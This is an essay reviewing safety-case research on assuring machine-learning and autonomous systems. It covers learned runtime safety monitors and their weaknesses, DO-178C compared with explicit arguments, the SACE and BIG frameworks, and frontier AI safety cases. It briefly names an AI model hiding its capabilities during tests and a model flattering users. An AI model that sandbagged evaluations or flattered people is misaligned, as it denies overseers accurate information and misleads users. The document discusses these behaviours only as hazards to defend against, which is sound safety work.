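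Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, address this second problem. They train another neural network to estimate, from the input alone, whether conditions are too poor for the main component. They tested the idea on a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs and is 98% accurate on clear images. They applied five levels of blur and five of haze to 4,110 images, which gave 25 sets and 102,750 images in all. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each set and labelled the set accordingly:

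- at 70% or more, the car drives normally (15 sets);
- between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed (7 sets);
- below 40%, it stops or hands control to a person (3 sets).

The monitor learned to assign images to these three groups and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for a monitor that always output "drive normally". But the labels describe whole sets of images, so the monitor predicts whether conditions are bad, not whether the classifier has misread a particular sign. The researchers also split the images at random after degrading them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the measured accuracy. The blur and haze were artificial and uniform across each image.

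Vardal and colleagues describe these experiments as initial and say the method needs validation on more realistic examples. They also point out that lenient thresholds would let the monitor miss dangerous conditions, while strict ones could cause so many false alarms that people ignore the monitor or switch it off.

A learned monitor adds its own assurance deficits. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli warn that further training of a neural network could in theory make its monitor less effective, for instance if the network learned to avoid the errors the monitor catches but kept making the others. Vardal and colleagues plan for developers to recreate the monitors when they retrain the component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that monitoring methods come from separate research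 communities and that each covers only part of the risk.

When a trigger fires, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a responsible organisation to assess the effect on the safety case. It may conclude that the system is still safe, perhaps because other sensors compensate or because the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur. Otherwise it must act, for instance by lowering the speed limit, keeping the cars out of certain places or grounding the fleet. A conclusion that the system is still safe is again open to confirmation bias, since a fleet owner has a financial reason to dismiss a bad result as a freak event. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for a written record of this reasoning, which at least allows somebody else to dispute it.

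Keeping a safety case under review in this way is part of what researchers call dynamic assurance. Denney and Pai (2024), who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, use the term for continued, justified confidence measured against an approved level of risk. *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos, 2024) combines measures of confidence that change during operation with recorded challenges to the argument. Hawkins's own publication list includes a 2026 workshop paper with Ryan Conmy, McDermid and Habli, "A Framework to Characterise Dynamic Safety Assurance", which, as its title indicates, offers a way of describing dynamic assurance. Judging whether any particular scheme keeps a system safe also requires evidence from operation.

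### Can developers find what they do not know?

Some researchers doubt that developers can be effective critics of their own work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning and proposes that developers make the strongest case they can while other people search for its weaknesses. Hawkins objects to leaving the criticism entirely to others because it would encourage developers to think only about the positive side. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) supports him on timing, noting that external reviewers usually get involved only periodically and towards the end.

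The two positions overlap, since Hawkins also requires independent review and values it for bringing in evidence from elsewhere. In his example, the developers could suspect from first principles that their hazard log was incomplete, but they learned about the allergic reactions from earlier experience with infusion pumps. Self-challenge is good at finding unquestioned assumptions but much less likely to reveal a failure that nobody on the team has heard of.

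Records of past failures can help with that. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists a paper by Rohlinger and colleagues on extracting "defeaters", another term for such challenges, from accident and incident reports. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters to counter confirmation bias on real systems. But a new technology has few accident reports, and they will not include failures that have never happened.

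### When should a regulator refuse?

Hawkins gives no figure or rule for deciding when too much doubt remains. His method can in principle lead to a refusal, because the top claim may turn out to be false and a claim without evidence leaves the case unfinished. But none of the five responses is to abandon the system, and two of them put off part of the answer until the system is in use. A developer in a hurry could respond to every awkward challenge by adding a monitor and give the regulator a case that looked complete.

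The regulator could ask what the first sign of trouble would be. If a camera is drifting out of alignment, a monitor can detect it before anyone is hurt, so it may be reasonable to approve the car and watch for drift. If a patient has an unknown allergy, the first sign may be a reaction, and a reporting process protects only the patients who come later. This second kind of doubt needs to be resolved before approval, or there should at least be a limit on how many people the system can harm while the developers try to resolve it.

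Hawkins is more definite about systems already in service. He says that if a new challenge threatens the safety case, operators may have to restrict or halt the system while they assess the problem. He also accepts that people may judge an argument robust enough despite a challenge, if they document their reasons and submit them to review. A regulator could consistently apply the same standard before approval, so that any doubt serious enough to halt a working system would also keep a new one out of service. Hawkins does not propose this rule, and the regulator would still have to decide which doubts are that serious.

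## Should regulators demand compliance with a standard or an explicit argument?

To decide which doubts are serious, a regulator can start from a published list of objectives or from an argument the developer wrote for the specific system. Hawkins and his co-authors have written about this choice since at least 2010, at first for conventional software. They favour the explicit argument but still give standards a substantial role.

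### What compliance shows about the software

Testers can rarely run safety-critical software for long enough to measure how often it fails. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), the target for aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic is less than one failure in a billion flying hours, but testing before release can generally demonstrate only a rate of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

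DO-178B, the predecessor of today's DO-178C, avoids this problem because it does not require a measured failure rate. It assigns software a level based on how much harm a failure could do, and higher levels require more objectives and more independent checking. But the standard states that developing software to a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. A systems engineer who asks for a numerical target may therefore receive only confirmation that the programmers followed the right process.

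The three authors want developers to address this inductive gap openly. A failure rate describes how often the software goes wrong, while confidence depends on how much people know about the software, and no formula converts one into the other. They also cite McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

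Habli, Hawkins and Kelly's remedy is an argument about the product itself. In one example, an air-to-air missile must not launch prematurely, with a target failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The design uses two different software components as interlocks, so that one can prevent the launch if the other fails. If the two failed independently, each could have a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, since the two probabilities multiply to give the target, and that would be far easier to test. But separately written programs can share mistakes, and they say that a precise revised figure would be problematic. The developer has to argue that the components are different enough, and then support the claims about each one with tests and analysis.

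Process still matters in this scheme because it determines whether anyone should trust the tests. The authors want developers to show, for example, that the testers were independent of the designers and that the tests covered every safety requirement. Developers can get much of this evidence by following DO-178B. They then use the explicit argument to explain what the evidence shows about premature launch, and may find that they need more. The authors accept that the final judgment remains subjective.

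### Aircraft brakes assured in two ways

Three years later, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared the approaches directly in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013). They worked out how a developer could assure the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, either with a safety case or under DO-178C, and compared the results on five criteria: clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort.

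The safety case did better on clarity and rationale because it set out the chain from a hazard to the evidence and gave reasons why the evidence was enough, whereas DO-178C left most of that reasoning implicit in its objectives. The result on review was more mixed. An assessor can check compliance with a list of objectives fairly easily, but an explicit argument makes it easier to judge whether the evidence supports the safety of this particular system.

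DO-178C is more predictable, because developers know in advance what the authority will expect. This matters to manufacturers, since discovering late in a project that the regulator wants different evidence can be very expensive. Developers also don't have to construct a new argument for each system and defend it to an assessor.

The study also found that DO-178C requires no explicit hazard analysis of the software. Other engineers analyse the aircraft's hazards and pass the results to the software team as requirements and a software level. The team can then show that its code meets the requirements without asking whether its own design has created a new way for the brakes to fail. A report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C and also notes the standard's "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process. This division of labour can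 work well, but it depends on the engineers who analyse the aircraft anticipating how the software might contribute to an accident.

Hawkins and his co-authors concluded that the approaches complement each other. A developer can follow DO-178C and also write an argument for why the resulting evidence is adequate for the system's hazards.

The comparison was a worked example by four researchers, all proponents of safety cases, who judged both approaches themselves. They did not give the task to separate teams, measure the hours each approach took or track how the software performed in service. Their findings on clarity and rationale are plausible, since a written argument is easier to inspect than an unwritten one, but the study cannot show that either approach produces safer brakes.

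### The case for stricter standards

Alan Wassyng, a software engineer at McMaster University in Canada, and his colleagues object that safety cases lack the prescriptive, domain-specific rules of other engineering fields. Structural engineers have already settled which properties of a concrete beam to calculate, and often how to calculate them, so an engineer designing one does not have to invent a new argument for why it will hold. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a set of slides that makes the same objection, describes the standards of classical engineering as "highly prescriptive, highly domain specific, highly product focused". Software standards, by contrast, are generic and specify almost nothing about the product.

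Hawkins and his co-authors share the second half of this complaint, since in the 2010 paper they also object to judging software by its process. In the slides, safety cases even get credit for a significant focus on the product. The two groups disagree about who should decide what the product has to satisfy. Under a safety case, the developer proposes the tests and thresholds, and the assessor has to judge them afresh each time. Wassyng and his colleagues want the profession to decide, so that a developer cannot choose a convenient test and then argue that it was sufficient.

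The case for demanding compliance with a standard is strongest where engineers have built many similar systems and know how they fail. Standards are harder to apply to machine learning. The stop-sign detector's threshold of 95% of frames came from one car's speed, braking and control software, so a committee could not sensibly impose it on every vehicle. It could still require every developer to derive such a threshold, test the detector in specified weather and report the results in the same form. That would give regulators some of the consistency of classical engineering while leaving each developer to justify its own threshold.

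Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little research on whether safety cases work. In their 2021 paper, they therefore treat prescriptive standards as a credible alternative and warn that the safety case community risks "a crisis of legitimacy".

They propose a study of airborne software that would compare three approaches:

- a safety case in GSN;
- a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable;
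- the documents that DO-178C requires.

Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers better understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards. They would then review safety reports to see whether the software caused fewer safety events over five years of operation.

The authors expect the answer to depend on the system. They hypothesise that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, but would ultimately reduce the number of safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. They also suggest that too much rigour, such as formal mathematical notation, might be counterproductive, because it could make communication harder and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise.

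The first hypothesis concerns the same kind of software as the 2013 comparison. If it is correct, that comparison used a system for which a better argument has little effect on safety, so its results may understate the value of an explicit argument for AI. But the second hypothesis is untested, since the paper proposes the study without carrying it out. Its authors are not certain that industry would pay for the study, and they consider observational case studies in real companies more practical.

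The two hypotheses suggest that what a regulator should demand depends on how novel the system is. The 2021 paper discusses the McDermid Square, a model that appeared in a British defence standard in 2007. Under this model, less familiar problems and solutions require more extensive argument and evidence, and more independence. Conventional brakes would then need little beyond compliance with a mature standard, while an autonomous taxiing system would need a full argument as well. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins present the square as a theory to test, so basing a regulator's demands on novelty is an inference from their work, not a rule they propose.

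### What regulators of AI would have to ask for

Hawkins's most basic request is for an explicit argument. In March 2022, about a year after York first published AMLAS, he told the University of York that it is hard to assure a system without a compelling argument about its ML model. He also said that there was "very little guidance or set standards in place" and that sectors everywhere were struggling to write guidelines fast enough. That description is now dated, and his own group's guidance refers readers to other published sources of good practice for autonomous systems.

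The argument also has to cover more than the model, as Hawkins told Lloyd's Register Foundation when York launched SACE later that year. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the details in the revised edition of the guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

SACE has eight stages. Developers first define what the system will do, where and in which situations. They identify hazardous scenarios by examining its decisions and its interactions with the environment, and then write a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and limits intended to control those hazards. In later stages, they carry these requirements into the design, look for new failures the design could introduce, and verify the result.

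One stage deals with operation outside the defined conditions. Suppose a delivery robot approved for dry pavements is caught in snow. Its developers would have to show that it can recognise it has left its operating context and has a strategy for minimising risk until it returns or a person takes over. A regulator who only examined performance in the approved conditions would not assess either ability.

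SACE leaves two large gaps for the regulator to fill. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the guidance covers only activities before deployment. It also assumes that someone has already produced an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues explain that this is difficult because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, and because the autonomous system's new risks have to be weighed against its possible safety benefits. Although the guidance does not say so, a regulator who requires SACE without setting or approving such a definition therefore leaves the most contentious decision to the developer.

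*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to include that decision in the safety case by placing an ethical argument above the technical ones. The ethical argument's central claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. A developer would have to show, for instance, that no group bears the system's risks without receiving any benefit. The technical arguments consist of one for the system, based on SACE, and others for the models inside it.

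The researchers want each technical choice to be traceable to a possible harm. One of their example models recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the change in dose and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8%. This is a convincing example of a hazard shaping a model's design, but it does not establish that the new model was safe. The 8% rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the comparison measures doses, not patient outcomes.

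General-purpose models are harder to fit into the scheme because their developers rarely specify an intended context. Habli and colleagues therefore divide the task. The developer should show, with high confidence, that the model has no behaviours that would be worrying in any context, such as hiding its capabilities during tests. Safety itself can be assessed only once someone has decided how to use the model. One could infer that a regulator might need one argument from the developer and another from the organisation that installs the model, such as a hospital. This arrangement would work only if the hospital could obtain the developer's evidence.

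The BIG argument is so far more of a framework than a tested method. The paper illustrates the parts with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, but does not apply the whole argument to any single system. It calls for case studies on real AI systems.

Regulators who demand an explicit argument need assessors who can find its flaws. In the 2010 paper, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly ask certification authorities to look for fallacies and counter-evidence instead of merely auditing compliance. Hawkins makes independent review a stage of his 2025 method. In *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK*, the University of York calls for training for regulators as well as for industry and policy makers. A regulator without such assessors would gain little from demanding safety cases. It might reasonably rely on a more prescriptive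 standard while it recruited them, though none of the York papers recommends this.

Hawkins says in his 2025 paper that the argument must also change when the system does. The BIG argument takes the same position for AI, where both the models and their uses change quickly. A practical consequence, again an inference, is that an approval should name the model version it covers and specify which changes require a new review.

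### Uptake by regulators

The clearest official use of York's methods is in British healthcare, where the NHS has published guidance to supplement AMLAS. York's programme worked with NHS Digital and the British Standards Institution on materials to help manufacturers of ML products meet existing regulatory requirements.

Its influence on the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, appears to have been more modest. In the University of York's *Making safety assurance "regulator friendly"*, the HSE inspector Nicholas Hall describes advising a project on robots that work alongside people. He says his relationship with the York programme will have somewhat influenced the HSE's developing policy on assuring autonomous systems, and may contribute to his work on international robot standards. But he thinks he would probably have reached a similar position without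 it, only more slowly. The article doesn't mention Hawkins or his methods, and York published it to show the programme's value.

### Safety cases at frontier AI companies

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted the term "safety case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies use safety cases when deciding whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to assess compliance. Each safety case would cover one system and complement the company's general policy for managing risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

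Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. Hawkins is not a co-author, though all three authors are at York and Habli also led the BIG paper. They mainly object that frontier safety cases tend to justify releasing a finished model because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the argument. They want a frontier safety case to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. It would cover decisions such as whether to change the training data to limit the information about weapons a model can provide.

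Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophes. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as an event that causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the possible damage reaches that threshold. Conventional safety engineers would record the hazard first and then assess its severity. Their approach would include smaller harms, such as psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. A regulator responsible for consumer products would presumably want to know about those harms.

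The critique is persuasive about what a conventional safety case contains, but it does not show that meeting this standard would make frontier models safer. It observes that the frontier proposals rely on the success of safety cases in other industries, yet an account Habli co-wrote in 2021 found little good evidence of that success. The standard is also difficult to apply in practice. An engineer can often explain how a change to an engine part makes a failure less likely, while the effect of a training decision on a language model is much harder to predict. The BIG paper acknowledges that designing frontier models for safety is perhaps one of the hardest objectives to achieve, and suggests applying the idea to how people use the models.

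Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn successful frontier safety arguments into fixed rules, because safety cases are supposed to remain flexible and specific to their context. Yet they also think industry standards, similar to the integrity levels used for cars, could clarify what developers have to achieve. A regulator could reconcile the two by specifying which hazards every developer must address and which tests they must report, then leaving each developer to argue that its results are good enough. Wassyng and his colleagues would probably want the regulator to set the pass marks too, but someone would first have to know which test results predict harm in use.
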